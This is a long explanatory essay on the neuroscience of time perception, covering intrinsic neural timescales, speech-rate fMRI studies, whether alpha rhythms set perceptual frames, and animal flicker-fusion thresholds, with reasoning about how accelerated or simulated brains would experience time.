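Later researchers have looked for timescales in brain signals without starting from descriptions of experience. An intrinsic neural timescale is roughly how long a region's activity stays similar to itself. To measure it, researchers correlate a recorded signal with a copy of itself shifted by some delay. The correlation is 1 with no delay and falls as the delay grows. The autocorrelation window is the delay at which the correlation has dropped to one half, which *Cross-species evidence for the refinement of intrinsic neural timescales* compares to a half-life. If the correlation falls exponentially, as e^(−t/τ) for a delay of t, the window is about 0.69τ. Speeding up every process by a factor of k divides both τ and the window by k.

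Studies of brain timescales don't all measure the same quantity. *The brain and its time* reports that some fMRI studies use the area under the correlation curve until it reaches zero, while studies of electrical signals use the half-way point or the delay at which the correlation falls to 1/e. Windows measured by different methods therefore can't simply be treated as equivalent.

A brain region's temporal receptive window is how far back in time an input can be and still affect the region's response. Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2014) mapped these windows in *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech*, using an earlier experiment in which they had cut a recorded story into words (about 0.7 seconds each), sentences (about 7.7 seconds) or paragraphs (about 38 seconds) and shuffled the pieces. The early auditory cortex responded reliably to every version,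 even the story played backwards, so it needs only a fraction of a second of context. Further along, regions needed intact words and then intact sentences. The temporo-parietal junction, at the border of the temporal and parietal lobes, responded reliably only when whole paragraphs were intact, and its window is about 30 seconds long. These windows cover much the same range as Varela's scales, but they lengthen gradually from sensory to higher regions, so they don't particularly support a division into three.

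Researchers don't yet know what sets the brain's timescales. According to *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* (2025), they may reflect physical properties of neurons, such as how quickly charge leaks through their membranes or how long synaptic currents last, or the way neurons in a population interact. The study found that timescales shorten when people direct their attention and lengthen when they hold a target in mind. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* (2026), based on recordings from 400 neural units in two monkeys, suggests that the parietal cortex controls timescales at the front of the brain. A region's timescale is therefore adjustable, but the processes that adjust it would also run faster in an accelerated brain.

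### Northoff's theory and the unconscious brain

The most ambitious theory built on these findings is the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, which Georg Northoff and Zirui Huang introduced in *How do the brain's time and space mediate consciousness* (2017). They propose that the way the brain's own activity is organised in time and space accounts for consciousness, and that four mechanisms explain four aspects of it. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) summarises the first three:

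- Nestedness accounts for the level of consciousness, such as being awake or in a coma. Slow fluctuations contain faster ones in a regular, scale-free pattern, and the brain's network has a "small-world" layout, in which a few long-range connections link mostly local clusters.
- Alignment accounts for content and its form. The brain fits its response to a stimulus into its ongoing fluctuations, for example by locking them to the stimulus in time.
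- Expansion accounts for the felt quality of experience. The activity that a stimulus sets off grows stronger and lasts longer.

The fourth mechanism makes contents available to the rest of cognition.

A uniform speedup preserves nestedness. In scale-free activity, the power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β for some exponent β. If every process runs k times faster, whatever happened at frequency f now happens at kf, so the power at f becomes proportional to 1/(f/k)^β, which is k^β/f^β. This changes the constant in front but not the exponent. Real brains are scale-free only over a limited range of frequencies, and that whole range moves up by a factor of k. The network layout also stays the same. Northoff and Huang do not discuss this case, but on their account an accelerated brain should have a normal level of consciousness.

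Alignment is different because it involves the outside world. At k = 1,000, a brain whose slow fluctuations normally take a second would go through 1,000 of them in that time, and could no longer lock them to a speaker's rhythm in the usual way. A virtual world that also ran 1,000 times faster would restore the match. The theory therefore suggests that an accelerated brain in the ordinary world would be conscious, but might perceive that world in an unusual form.

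The evidence for the theory comes largely from states of reduced consciousness. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Timescales of Intrinsic BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity* that electrical recordings shift towards fluctuations slower than one cycle per second in these states. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (2025) compared awake and anaesthetised animals of several species, including mice and nematode worms, and found that different anaesthetics change local activity in similar ways. *Spectral peak analysis and intrinsic neural timescales* (2024) reports longer intrinsic timescales in patients with disorders of consciousness, from minimally conscious to vegetative states, than in healthy people. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025), a guide for clinicians,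 already includes the autocorrelation window among its measures.

Slower brains seem to be less conscious, but this doesn't refute the view that only ratios matter, because the patients' brains are not simply slower versions of healthy ones. If a healthy brain ran at half speed, its autocorrelation windows would double in length and its alpha peak would move from about 10 cycles per second to about 5. In the patients, alpha peaks are uncommon and weak. Their injuries have changed the pattern of activity as well as its pace, and either change might explain the loss of consciousness. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a brain in which every timescale had stretched by the same factor.

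*Auditory inputs modulate intrinsic neuronal timescales during sleep* (2023) reports that sounds still alter neuronal timescales in sleepers, though it notes that few studies have looked at this. Flexible timescales are therefore probably not enough for consciousness, unless the sleepers were dreaming.

*An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* (2024) raises a version of Grush's complaint against Northoff. It accepts much of Northoff's theory but objects that the theory treats the time of brain activity and the time of experience as the same, whereas to a phenomenologist experienced time is a different kind of thing. If that is right, even perfect knowledge of the brain's timescales would not tell us how long an experience feels. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* (2026) proposes more modestly that combining events over time is necessary for conscious processing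 but is not its whole basis.

### Stories at half speed and double speed

Lerner and colleagues varied the pace of speech instead of comparing different brains or states, as the studies above do. They played a seven-minute spoken story at 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200% of its original duration, without altering the pitch of the speaker's voice. Fifteen people heard each version in an fMRI scanner. If each region has a timescale fixed in seconds, different regions should take over when the pace changes. If an early region stores the speech and passes it on at a constant rate, only that region's response should follow the pace. If the brain rescales its processing, every region should show the same response as before, stretched or compressed to match the speech.

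The researchers stretched or squeezed each recorded response to the story's original length and compared it with responses from 11 other people who had heard the story at normal speed. Because fMRI tracks blood flow, which reacts slowly, they first simulated the procedure with electrical recordings from inside one patient's brain. The simulation confirmed that the procedure could detect rescaling even at double speed. Another 20 people listened in a mock scanner and repeated each sentence.

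| Duration of the story | Words repeated correctly | Gist understood | Did rescaled brain responses match those at normal speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (double speed) | 62% | 65% | Much less well |
| 75% | 84% | 87% | Yes |
| 100% | 89% | 94% | (the comparison) |
| 150% | 87% | 92% | Yes |
| 200% (half speed) | 87% | 91% | Yes |

In the temporo-parietal junction, the correlations were 0.32 at 75% duration, 0.23 at 150% and 0.24 at 200%. These are about as high as the correlation between two groups who both heard the story at normal speed. At 50% duration, the correlation in this region was significantly lower, and it was lower in most other regions too.

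Lerner and colleagues conclude that the brain accumulates information on a relative timescale, and that researchers should measure a region's window in units of information, such as words or sentences. Their own data limit this conclusion, as does an experiment they cite by Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg. Speech at triple speed is hard to follow, but people understand it again if each 40-millisecond piece is followed by 80 milliseconds of silence. The pieces are still compressed, but the total length is back to normal. So hearing can cope with the compressed sounds, and later stages must need more time per piece.

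Vagharchakian, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2012), in *A Temporal Bottleneck in the Language Comprehension Network*, had already used fMRI to look for such a limit, presenting spoken and written sentences at five compression rates down to 20% of their natural duration. They argued that the higher stages of language processing run at a fixed speed. Lerner and colleagues reply that isolated 2.8-second sentences do not engage those stages the way a continuous story does. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why the responses failed to keep up at double speed.

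Newer recordings suggest that timescales in hearing are less flexible than they had seemed. In *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time* (2025), Sam Norman-Haignere and his colleagues tested whether the auditory cortex combines sound over a fixed length of time or over a unit of speech. They recorded from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients, who heard an audiobook passage at normal speed and then more slowly, according to the University of Rochester's *Millisecond Windows of Time May Be Key to How We Hear*. The window over which the cortex combined sound hardly changed, staying at about 100 milliseconds, for example, instead of lengthening with the words. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* (2025) reports the same for single neurons in ferrets, whose windows of roughly 15 to 150 milliseconds kept their length when the sounds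 were stretched or compressed twofold.

The fixed windows that Norman-Haignere and his colleagues found in the auditory cortex conflict less than they seem to with the evidence for rescaling. Suppose a region averages sound over a fixed 100 milliseconds. The loudness of a story rises and falls over seconds, so at half speed the region's output would trace nearly the same curve, stretched to twice the length. An fMRI scan that takes a picture every 1.5 seconds would then show rescaling even though the window had stayed fixed. This explanation works less well for the temporo-parietal junction, where a fixed 30-second window would hold only half as much of the story at half speed. The case for relative timescales is therefore strongest for the higher regions beyond the auditory cortex.

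"Absolute time" in these studies means that the window does not depend on the speech, not that it would stay the same if the neurons themselves sped up. If membranes and synapses set a window of 100 milliseconds, it would shrink to 0.1 milliseconds in a brain, or a simulation of one, in which everything ran 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000). Neither experiment changed the speed of the brain, so neither gives a reason to think that experience needs a window of a particular length in seconds.

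The experiments give a rough idea of what happens when a brain and its surroundings run at different speeds. Someone whose brain ran twice as fast would hear a story much as the listeners did at 200% duration, except that voices would also sound an octave lower. Judging by the results, she would follow it well. Someone whose brain ran at half speed would be like the listeners at 50% duration, and would miss about a third of what was said. At k = 1,000, a word that takes 0.7 seconds to say would last as long, relative to the listener's brain activity, as a 12-minute speech does for other people. Lerner and colleagues already expect that speech at a quarter of normal speed may strain working memory. They suspect that the brain's flexibility reflects the range of speeds at which useful information reaches people in everyday life. If so, the limit comes from the speeds the brain has adapted to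 in its environment.

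## Does perception come in cycles whose length a brain rhythm sets?

Varela connected the shortest of his three timescales, a tenth of a second, with the alpha rhythm, which has roughly ten cycles per second. Other researchers go further and propose that vision works in cycles, one for each alpha wave, and that two events within the same cycle tend to look simultaneous. If they are right, a person with a faster alpha rhythm should be able to tell events apart at shorter intervals. Researchers have tested this prediction on hundreds of people and still disagree about it.

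### From psychological moments to perceptual cycles

*Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White, 2018) traces the link with alpha to 1947, when Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch suggested that the cortex scans its input in cycles. Stroud developed this into the idea of the "psychological moment", which he thought lasted about 100 milliseconds but could range from 50 or less to about 200. In his theory, everything within a moment seems to happen at once, and people infer motion from the differences between successive moments, much as a film shows motion through a series of stills.

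The idea that perception comes in cycles had few supporters when VanRullen and Koch (2003) revived it in *Is perception discrete or continuous?* They argued that continuous perception can't explain many experimental results, and that brain oscillations could divide processing into separate epochs. In *Perceptual Cycles*, VanRullen (2016) grants that hard evidence was lacking at the time, and he separates two claims. On the rhythmic view, the brain processes sensory input more efficiently at one phase of each cycle than at the opposite phase. On the discrete view, the brain sorts events into separate snapshots, and an event that comes too late for one snapshot has to wait for the next.

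VanRullen thinks the difference is a matter of degree, and he supports this with a simple model. Suppose the brain's response to a flash builds up and then fades, and a person sees the flash when the response crosses a threshold. If a rhythm keeps raising and lowering the threshold, people will see a faint flash at one phase and miss it at another. They will see a strong flash every time, but its response will cross the threshold slightly earlier or later depending on the phase. A rhythm that only changes sensitivity can therefore also make two strong flashes seem closer together or further apart than they were. But this distortion doesn't divide experience into frames, and experience would have a countable rate only if it came in frames.

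VanRullen's laboratory combined ten of its own experiments, each with 9 to 18 observers, in which the stimulus stayed the same but what people saw varied from trial to trial. The phase of the brain's rhythms just before the stimulus helped to predict what they would see, mainly at frequencies from 5 to 15 cycles per second (hertz). The effect peaked at 7 and 11 hertz, which would correspond to cycles of about 143 and 91 milliseconds. VanRullen suspects that the faster rhythm belongs to visual processing and the slower one to attention, though he calls this speculative. He has given up the older idea that a single central rhythm samples everything.

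Phase explained only about 10 to 20% of the variation between trials. Noise in the recordings and in people's decisions probably hides part of the effect, so nobody knows how much perception varies over a cycle.

### What a faster rhythm should do

The length of a cycle in milliseconds is 1,000 divided by the frequency in hertz, so a cycle lasts 100 milliseconds at 10 hertz and about 77 at 13. The simplest version of the discrete view makes a prediction about two very brief flashes based on this length. Suppose the flashes are d milliseconds apart, a cycle lasts T milliseconds, and the first flash is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle. If d is smaller than T, the second flash lands in the next cycle when the first comes during the last d milliseconds of its own cycle, which has a probability of d/T.

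| Alpha frequency | Length of a cycle | Chance that flashes 40 ms apart fall in different cycles | Gap at which the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hertz | 125 ms | 32% | 63 ms |
| 10 hertz | 100 ms | 40% | 50 ms |
| 13 hertz | 77 ms | 52% | 38 ms |

This is a sketch, since real flashes have a duration and may disturb the rhythm. But its numbers are about the right size. Samaha and Romei's *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception* reports that adults can usually tell two flashes from one when they are 40 to 60 milliseconds apart. The expected effect is small, because going from one end of the alpha range to the other changes the critical gap by only about 25 milliseconds, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

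### One flash or two?

Samaha and Postle (2015) ran the experiment that drew most attention to the prediction, reported in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*. They showed people either two 40-millisecond flashes with a gap of 10 to 50 milliseconds, or a single flash as long as the whole two-flash sequence, so that people couldn't use total duration to tell them apart. From each person's answers, they worked out the gap that person needed to tell two flashes from one. They also recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, both while the person's eyes were closed and during the 700 milliseconds before each trial's flashes.

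Data from 20 of the 23 participants were usable. People with a faster alpha rhythm needed a shorter gap between the flashes. The correlation was −0.50 for the eyes-closed frequency and −0.61 for the frequency just before the flashes, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Neither the strength of the alpha rhythm nor the peak frequencies of slower and faster rhythms predicted the gap.

Samaha and Postle explain the result with an example in which two flashes and the 30-millisecond gap between them last 110 milliseconds in all. The whole sequence fits into one 110-millisecond cycle, but if a person's cycles last 85 milliseconds, part of the second flash falls into the next one. They acknowledge that a person who reports one flash may have missed the other because it came at a bad phase, rather than fusing the two. That would support the rhythmic view, not frames. They suggest repeating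 the experiment with two different patterns, such as stripes in two directions. People who fused the flashes would see a grid, while people who missed one would see only one set of stripes.

Each person's alpha rhythm was also slightly faster before correct answers than before wrong ones. This makes it less likely that a lasting difference between people, such as age, explains the correlation. But the shift was tiny, and Samaha and Postle compare it with shifts of about 0.04 hertz in earlier work. A shift of that size would shorten a 10-hertz cycle by 0.4 milliseconds, far too little to move many flashes into a different cycle. They suggest that scalp recordings understate the change because they mix signals from the neurons that matter for the task with signals from many that don't.

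Researchers can also use sound to measure the length of the visual window. When a single flash comes with two beeps in quick succession, people often see two flashes, but the illusion fades when the beeps are more than about 100 milliseconds apart. Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, measured this limit in 22 people by varying the delay between the beeps from 36 to 204 milliseconds. People with longer alpha cycles tended to have longer windows, with a correlation of 0.70.

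Cecere and colleagues then tried to change the rhythm. They passed a weak alternating current through the back of the head in 12 people, at each person's own alpha frequency, 2 hertz above it or 2 hertz below it. The window lasted 97.9 milliseconds at the person's own frequency, 92.7 at the faster one and 106.4 at the slower one. The stimulation changed how often people saw the illusion only when the beeps were close to 100 milliseconds apart, so it seems to have moved the edge of the window without making people more prone to the illusion in general.

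This is stronger evidence for a causal link than a correlation would be, but the window changed less than the simple theory predicts. If someone's rhythm went from 10 to 12 hertz, each cycle would be about 17 milliseconds shorter, and if it went from 10 to 8 hertz, each would be 25 milliseconds longer. The window changed by about 5 and 9 milliseconds respectively, roughly a third as much. The current may have shifted the rhythm only part of the way, or the cycle may be only one of the things that determine the window.

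### A failure to replicate

Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, tested 20 people over several days, showing them one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two. They separated sensitivity (how well someone tells one flash from two) from bias (a tendency to give one of the answers regardless of what was shown). They found no effect of alpha frequency on either, whether they compared different people or trials from the same person.

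Samaha and Romei collected the 27 experiments they could find that compared people's alpha frequencies with the timing of their visual or audiovisual perception. The average correlation in every experiment, including Buergers and Noppeney's, was in the predicted direction. The combined correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.53), so alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people in perceptual timing. Many experiments had reported several correlations from the same participants. When Samaha and Romei counted all 75 correlations separately, 27 of them from Buergers and Noppeney, the combined figure fell to 0.31.

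If the true correlation is 0.46, as Samaha and Romei estimate, an experiment with 20 people has only slightly more than an even chance of finding it at the usual level of significance, so one failure is unsurprising. But a correlation among 20 people has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so small studies that find a link will tend to exaggerate it. Journals may also publish such studies more readily than failures. Samaha and Romei found a few suspiciously large effects, though they calculate that it would take 252 unpublished studies with no correlation to make the overall effect negligible, or 112 with a higher threshold for negligible. They did not keep a complete record of the studies they screened, and both have published experiments that support the link.

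Samaha and Romei also criticise the design of the failed replication. Buergers and Noppeney showed the flashes 15 degrees to the left of where people were looking, which is about where the average person's left eye has its blind spot. Some participants may therefore have been using only one eye, which makes this kind of judgement harder. Single flashes were also shorter than pairs, so after five days of practice people might have learned to judge by total duration. These problems could reasonably explain a weak correlation between people. They explain less well the lack of an effect within each person, because Buergers and Noppeney had many trials and Samaha and Romei admit that they were better placed to detect it.

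Some replications have supported the link. Gray and Emmanouil repeated Samaha and Postle's design with 31 people and found the correlation again, but not when they put a flickering ring around the flashes. Deodato and Melcher also found it with 38 people, though Samaha and Romei point out that it broke down when the analysis included people whose answers varied a lot from trial to trial. A critical review, *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception* (2024), calls the evidence contentious. *Auditory stimuli extend the temporal window of visual integration* proposes that sounds lengthen the visual window by altering the alpha rhythm, which might reconcile the conflicting results, but a reviewer for eLife advised against drawing that conclusion.

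More recent work suggests that any link is limited to certain tasks. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) accepts the evidence on two flashes, but did not find that alpha frequency explains illusions in which a moving object appears in the wrong place. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) supports a link between alpha frequency and the time window in which people combine signals from their own bodies. *Beyond the Peak* (2017) found no correlation between the frequency of people's brain rhythms and how well they could tell two touches apart.

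The link could also have a more general explanation than sampling. Samaha and Romei note that alpha frequency correlates with processing speed in many cognitive tasks, so it might reflect how efficiently a brain works overall. Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia, whose alpha rhythm is usually slower. Participants had to make out a target masked by a later image. Alpha frequency was linked to performance even when the target and mask were more than one cycle apart and so could not share a cycle.

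### Cycles without frames

Even if the correlation is real, it wouldn't show that experience comes in frames, because the rhythmic view also predicts that a faster rhythm helps people separate two flashes. With more good phases per second, the second flash is less likely to go unseen. If experience were discrete, we might also expect a faster alpha rhythm to make the brain's first responses to an image come earlier, but *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses* (2023) found no such connection. Samaha and Romei think that this result, together with evidence that alpha phase mainly changes the size of early responses and not their timing, could favour the rhythmic view.

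White reviews the case for frames and finds many problems with it, though he doesn't think anyone has refuted the idea. Different experiments suggest different frame lengths. Periodic activity in the brain doesn't prove that experience is periodic. Perception adjusts its timing to the demands of the task, while a frame with a regular length should be fairly inflexible. Hearing is a problem for any theory in which one frame covers all the senses, since people can hear two clicks about 5 milliseconds apart as separate, and an alpha cycle is about twenty times longer than that.

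A succession of still frames should also look jerky. White mentions a patient who had lost the ability to see motion and could not tell when to stop pouring tea, because she saw a series of static images. Ordinary vision is not like even a speeded-up version of hers. Defenders of frames can answer that the brain smears information across the boundaries or fills in the gaps, as it does for the blind spot. If so, people cannot notice the frames in their own experience, and researchers need other evidence for them.

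The psychophysicist Michael Herzog agrees that conscious perception is discrete, but thinks its moments can be much longer than an alpha cycle. His main evidence is postdiction, in which a later event changes how an earlier one looks. For example, when a red disc flashes and then a green disc flashes beside it, people see one disc moving across and turning green on the way. The brain has no information about the second colour until the green disc appears, so the experience of the change must form after the green flash. Samaha and Romei acknowledge that such effects imply windows of hundreds of milliseconds, and cite Herzog's 2020 work with Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Adrien Doerig.

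Neuroscience News' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?* describes the 2020 model as a combination of the continuous and discrete views. *Time Slices*, by Herzog, Thomas Kammer and Frank Scharnowski (2016), presents an earlier version. In the model, the brain analyses what it sees unconsciously, almost continuously and with fine temporal resolution, and conscious perception follows only when the analysis is complete. Quartz's *A "time slice" theory of consciousness* gives the delay as up to 400 milliseconds. If conscious moments came 400 milliseconds apart, each would span four alpha cycles. A faster alpha rhythm could then sharpen the unconscious analysis without changing the number of conscious moments. Herzog's model doesn't require this, but the possibility means that a result about two flashes can't settle how often experience updates.

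### Sharper timing or longer time?

If each cycle were a frame of experience, and Merino-Rajme were right that an event feels longer the more frames it fills, a one-second event should feel longer to someone with a faster rhythm. It would fill 13 cycles at 13 hertz and only 10 at 10 hertz. But a faster rhythm might instead give the brain more samples of the event. The brain could then judge the event's duration more precisely without judging it to be longer, just as a finer ruler measures a table more precisely without adding to its length.

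Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, compared these possibilities in 55 people. In one task, people watched a dot for 300 to 1,100 milliseconds and estimated its duration on a slider. In another, they judged which of two dots had lasted longer. People with faster alpha gave more consistent estimates, with a correlation of −0.30 between alpha frequency and the spread of their answers. They were also better at comparing the durations of dots of constant brightness (0.37), but not of flickering dots. Their estimates were not longer on average (0.08). Alpha frequency was also unrelated to critical flicker fusion, the rate above which a flashing light looks steady, which suggests that even temporal resolution isn't a single ability.

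The lack of bias is weaker evidence about felt duration than it seems. Someone whose alpha rhythm has always run at 13 cycles per second would have learned to call 13 cycles one second, and would give the same answer as everyone else even if every second felt longer to them. The participants also practised with feedback on the correct durations, which would have removed much of any remaining bias. The experiment shows that faster alpha goes with more precise timing, but comparisons between people can hardly show whose seconds feel longer.

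A better test would change one person's rhythm and compare their judgements of time before and after. Morrow and colleagues describe two attempts. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues asked people to compare visual stimuli with a memorised 500-millisecond standard. People judged stimuli as longer when electrical stimulation was 2 hertz above their alpha frequency and shorter when it was 2 hertz below, but their precision did not change. In a very similar task with a one-second standard, stimulation had no effect. Both studies were small. Among comparisons between people, one small study found a link between alpha frequency and bias at around 400 milliseconds, while a 2025 study by Frisoni and colleagues, with 50 participants, found a link with precision but none with bias.

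No study has established that faster alpha makes time feel longer. Mioni's experiment comes closest, but it needs a larger replication. Even a successful replication would not show whether the stimuli felt longer or only seemed longer in comparison with the remembered standard.

Even if perception comes in frames, the number of frames may not determine how long an event feels. In experiments by Albert Michotte, one moving shape bumps into another. If the second shape waits between 56 and 140 milliseconds before it moves, it seems to stick briefly. Tim Shallice proposed that people perceive sticking when the shapes touch for the whole of one psychological moment. White objects that events within a moment are supposed to seem simultaneous, so the moment has no felt duration and can't explain an impression that plainly lasts. *Time Slices* proposes instead that the brain encodes duration as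 a quantity attached to an event, much as it encodes colour. A single frame could then present an event as long.

### If alpha really set the frame rate

The conclusions for the four test cases depend on which part of the evidence one accepts. None of the researchers above discusses accelerated minds, so what follows is inference. It starts by assuming the strongest reading, on which each alpha cycle is one frame of visual experience, and a speedup factor of 1,000.

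In the accelerated brain, the neurons that produce the alpha rhythm run 1,000 times faster, so a 10-hertz rhythm becomes a 10,000-hertz one and each cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds. This person would have 10,000 visual frames per clock second and could distinguish two flashes 0.05 milliseconds apart about half the time. If felt duration is a count of frames, a clock second would feel like 1,000 seconds, as on the step-count view. In a neuromorphic copy whose circuits physically produce the rhythm, frame rate and felt duration would likewise depend on how fast those circuits run.

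A fast simulation reproduces the rhythm only if its model of the brain is detailed enough to generate one. If it is, the simulated person goes through the same number of cycles per simulated second at any processor speed. In a simulation that runs 1,000 times slower than the brain, one cycle takes 100 seconds by the clock, so two flashes 30 seconds apart in the ordinary world would fall in the same cycle 70% of the time. Whether a rhythm that a computer only calculates can play the same role as a physical one is a separate question, which matters more for theories that tie experience to gamma rhythms, resonance, electromagnetic fields or, in Hameroff's case, quantum events.

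On the rhythmic view, perception has no frames to count. All four minds would still have temporal resolution in proportion to their speed, but the alpha findings would not be evidence of how long their experiences felt.

Morrow's result does not show that the accelerated person's hour would feel normal. People with faster alpha differ from others by a few hertz in one rhythm, while the accelerated brain speeds up every process that could contribute to felt time, including thought and memory. The alpha studies do bear on whether a visual moment must last a fixed number of milliseconds. Ordinary people's alpha cycles range from about 77 to 125 milliseconds, and the window in Cecere's experiment moved when the stimulation changed. If the rhythm matters, the brain's own cycle sets the limit. But these experiments cover only frequencies within a few hertz of 10 Hz, so the relationship could break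 down far outside that range.

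## Do animals that see faster flicker experience time more slowly?

Human alpha rhythms vary by only a few hertz, but the speed of vision varies far more between species. A small bird can see flicker in a light that looks steady to a person, while a cane toad stops responding to flicker at a rate people find slow. Many writers, including some of the biologists who study these differences, infer that animals with faster vision see the world in something like slow motion. If they are right, some animals already experience more time in an hour than people do.

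### Finding the threshold

An animal's critical flicker fusion threshold is the rate above which a flashing light looks steady to it. Researchers measure it with behavioural experiments or electroretinograms. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) describes a behavioural experiment in which chickens got food for choosing correctly between a flickering window and a steady one. The experimenters varied the flicker rate and brightness until the chickens could no longer tell the windows apart. An electroretinogram needs no training. Researchers touch a wire to the surface of the eye, record the eye's electrical response to a flashing light, and find the rate at which the eye stops responding to each flash.

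The methods can give different answers because the retina is only the first stage of vision. If a retina keeps up with 100 flashes per second but later stages blend them, an eye recording will pick up flicker that the animal doesn't see. Behavioural thresholds are often lower for this reason, and Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* argues that they are the better guide to experience. But they are rarer. Of the 93 measurements collected in *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* (Inger et al., 2014), 74 came from eye recordings.

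In the table, the figures for the eel, shark, owls and dog come from Healy and colleagues, the toad's from Inger and colleagues, and the squirrel's from Rethink Priorities. The snail's and beetle's come from a 2022 review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, and the human figure comes from Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026).

| Animal | Threshold in hertz | Method, where the source gives it |
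|---|---|---|
| Giant African snail | 0.57 | |
| Cane toad | 6.7 | |
| European eel | 14 | Behaviour |
| Blacknose shark | 18 | Eye recording |
| Great horned owl | 45 | Eye recording |
| Human | about 60 | |
| Short-eared owl | 70 | Eye recording |
| Dog | 80 | Behaviour |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | |
| Black fire beetle | 300 to 500 | Recording from a pit organ |

The beetle's figure is doubtful. It comes from a heat-detecting organ, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that the measurement was inaccurate. The human figure depends on the conditions. *Assessing Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency* gives 35 to 40 hertz as typical for adults, and cites studies with ranges as wide as 22 to 90. According to *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing*, some researchers have found that people can distinguish 500-hertz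 flicker from a steady light. The researchers attribute this to rapid eye movements along the edges of the image.

### Why some animals see faster

Healy and colleagues collected the highest known flicker thresholds of 34 vertebrate species and tested what predicted them, allowing for the resemblance between closely related species. Small animals with fast metabolisms that live in bright light had the highest thresholds. The researchers' explanation is that fast vision uses a lot of energy and is worthwhile only if the body can react in time, which is harder for a large body.

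In their statistical model, the threshold is about 13 hertz higher for each tenfold increase in metabolic rate per gram and about 2 hertz lower for each extra 10 kilograms of body weight. It is about 41 hertz lower in animals that live in dim light, roughly the difference that a thousandfold change in metabolic rate would make. So the threshold seems to depend at least as much on the conditions in which the eye works as on the animal's overall pace of life.

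The model also misses some large differences between species. It predicts thresholds of 95 to 97 hertz for blue tits, pied flycatchers and collared flycatchers, which weigh 11 to 15 grams. In the behavioural tests reported in *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (Boström and colleagues, 2016), the fastest of these birds could see flicker at about 145 hertz. Budgerigars are also small and active, but the best of those trained for *The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited* (Boström, Haller and colleagues, 2016) reached only 93 hertz.

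A team from Trinity College Dublin and the University of Galway has since compared 237 species, from starfish to dragonflies. Flying species had flicker thresholds about twice as high as those of other animals, and predators that chase fast prey had higher thresholds than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. Species from bright habitats also tended to have faster vision, but *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* (2026) describes three Puerto Rican lizards, from forest shade, partial shade and full sun, whose eyes gave nearly the same thresholds.

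Flicker thresholds also vary among people. *The speed of sight* (Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024) reports a difference of roughly 30 hertz between the highest and lowest thresholds in healthy volunteers. If felt time were proportional to the threshold, someone who stopped seeing flicker at 65 hertz would feel almost twice as much time pass per hour as someone who stopped at 35 (both figures are illustrative). A difference that large should show up in ordinary life, for example in how slow other people's speech seemed, so the result counts against simple proportionality.

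### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Jason Schukraft made the most detailed attempt to connect flicker thresholds with felt time, in work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities meant to help animal charities compare the suffering of different species. *The Subjective Experience of Time* (Schukraft 2020) defines a faster rate of subjective experience as more subjective moments per unit of objective time. Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Schukraft distinguishes this from the ordinary sense that time is dragging, and he thinks many such distortions arise in memory.

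He estimates a 70% chance that species differ in their rates of experience in a way that matters morally. He relies on people's reports that time slowed down during emergencies or on certain drugs, and on differences between animals in behaviour, neurology and temporal resolution. He concludes from 13 measures that the fastest and slowest species differ by no more than a factor of 100, with humans roughly in the middle, and he thinks the evidence suggests that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people.

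Schukraft is more cautious about flicker by itself. In the Rethink Priorities essay, he gives about a 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track felt time under ideal conditions, meaning among animals that live in bright places, depend heavily on vision and behave flexibly. Thresholds can track differences in felt time only if there are any, so dividing this 40% by the 70% chance that differences exist gives about a 57% chance that thresholds track them if they exist.

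Flicker thresholds alone are also not enough to support the 2-to-10 range. The fastest flycatcher's threshold of 145 hertz is about 2.4 times a human threshold of 60 hertz and 3.9 times one of 37 hertz. Schukraft warns that even a reliable difference in thresholds need not mean a proportional difference in experience.

### From flicker to felt time in four steps

Written out strictly, the inference from fast vision to slow time has four premises:

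1. An animal with a higher flicker threshold consciously sees changes at a finer timescale.
2. An animal that consciously sees changes at a finer timescale has more moments of visual experience per second.
3. Its other experiences, such as thoughts and pains, speed up along with its vision.
4. The more moments of experience a second contains, the longer it feels.

Schukraft thinks flicker thresholds might correlate with felt time without causing it, which would make them evidence of it rather than a direct measurement. His argument therefore doesn't need every premise to hold for every animal. But if one of the premises usually fails, there is little reason to expect a correlation.

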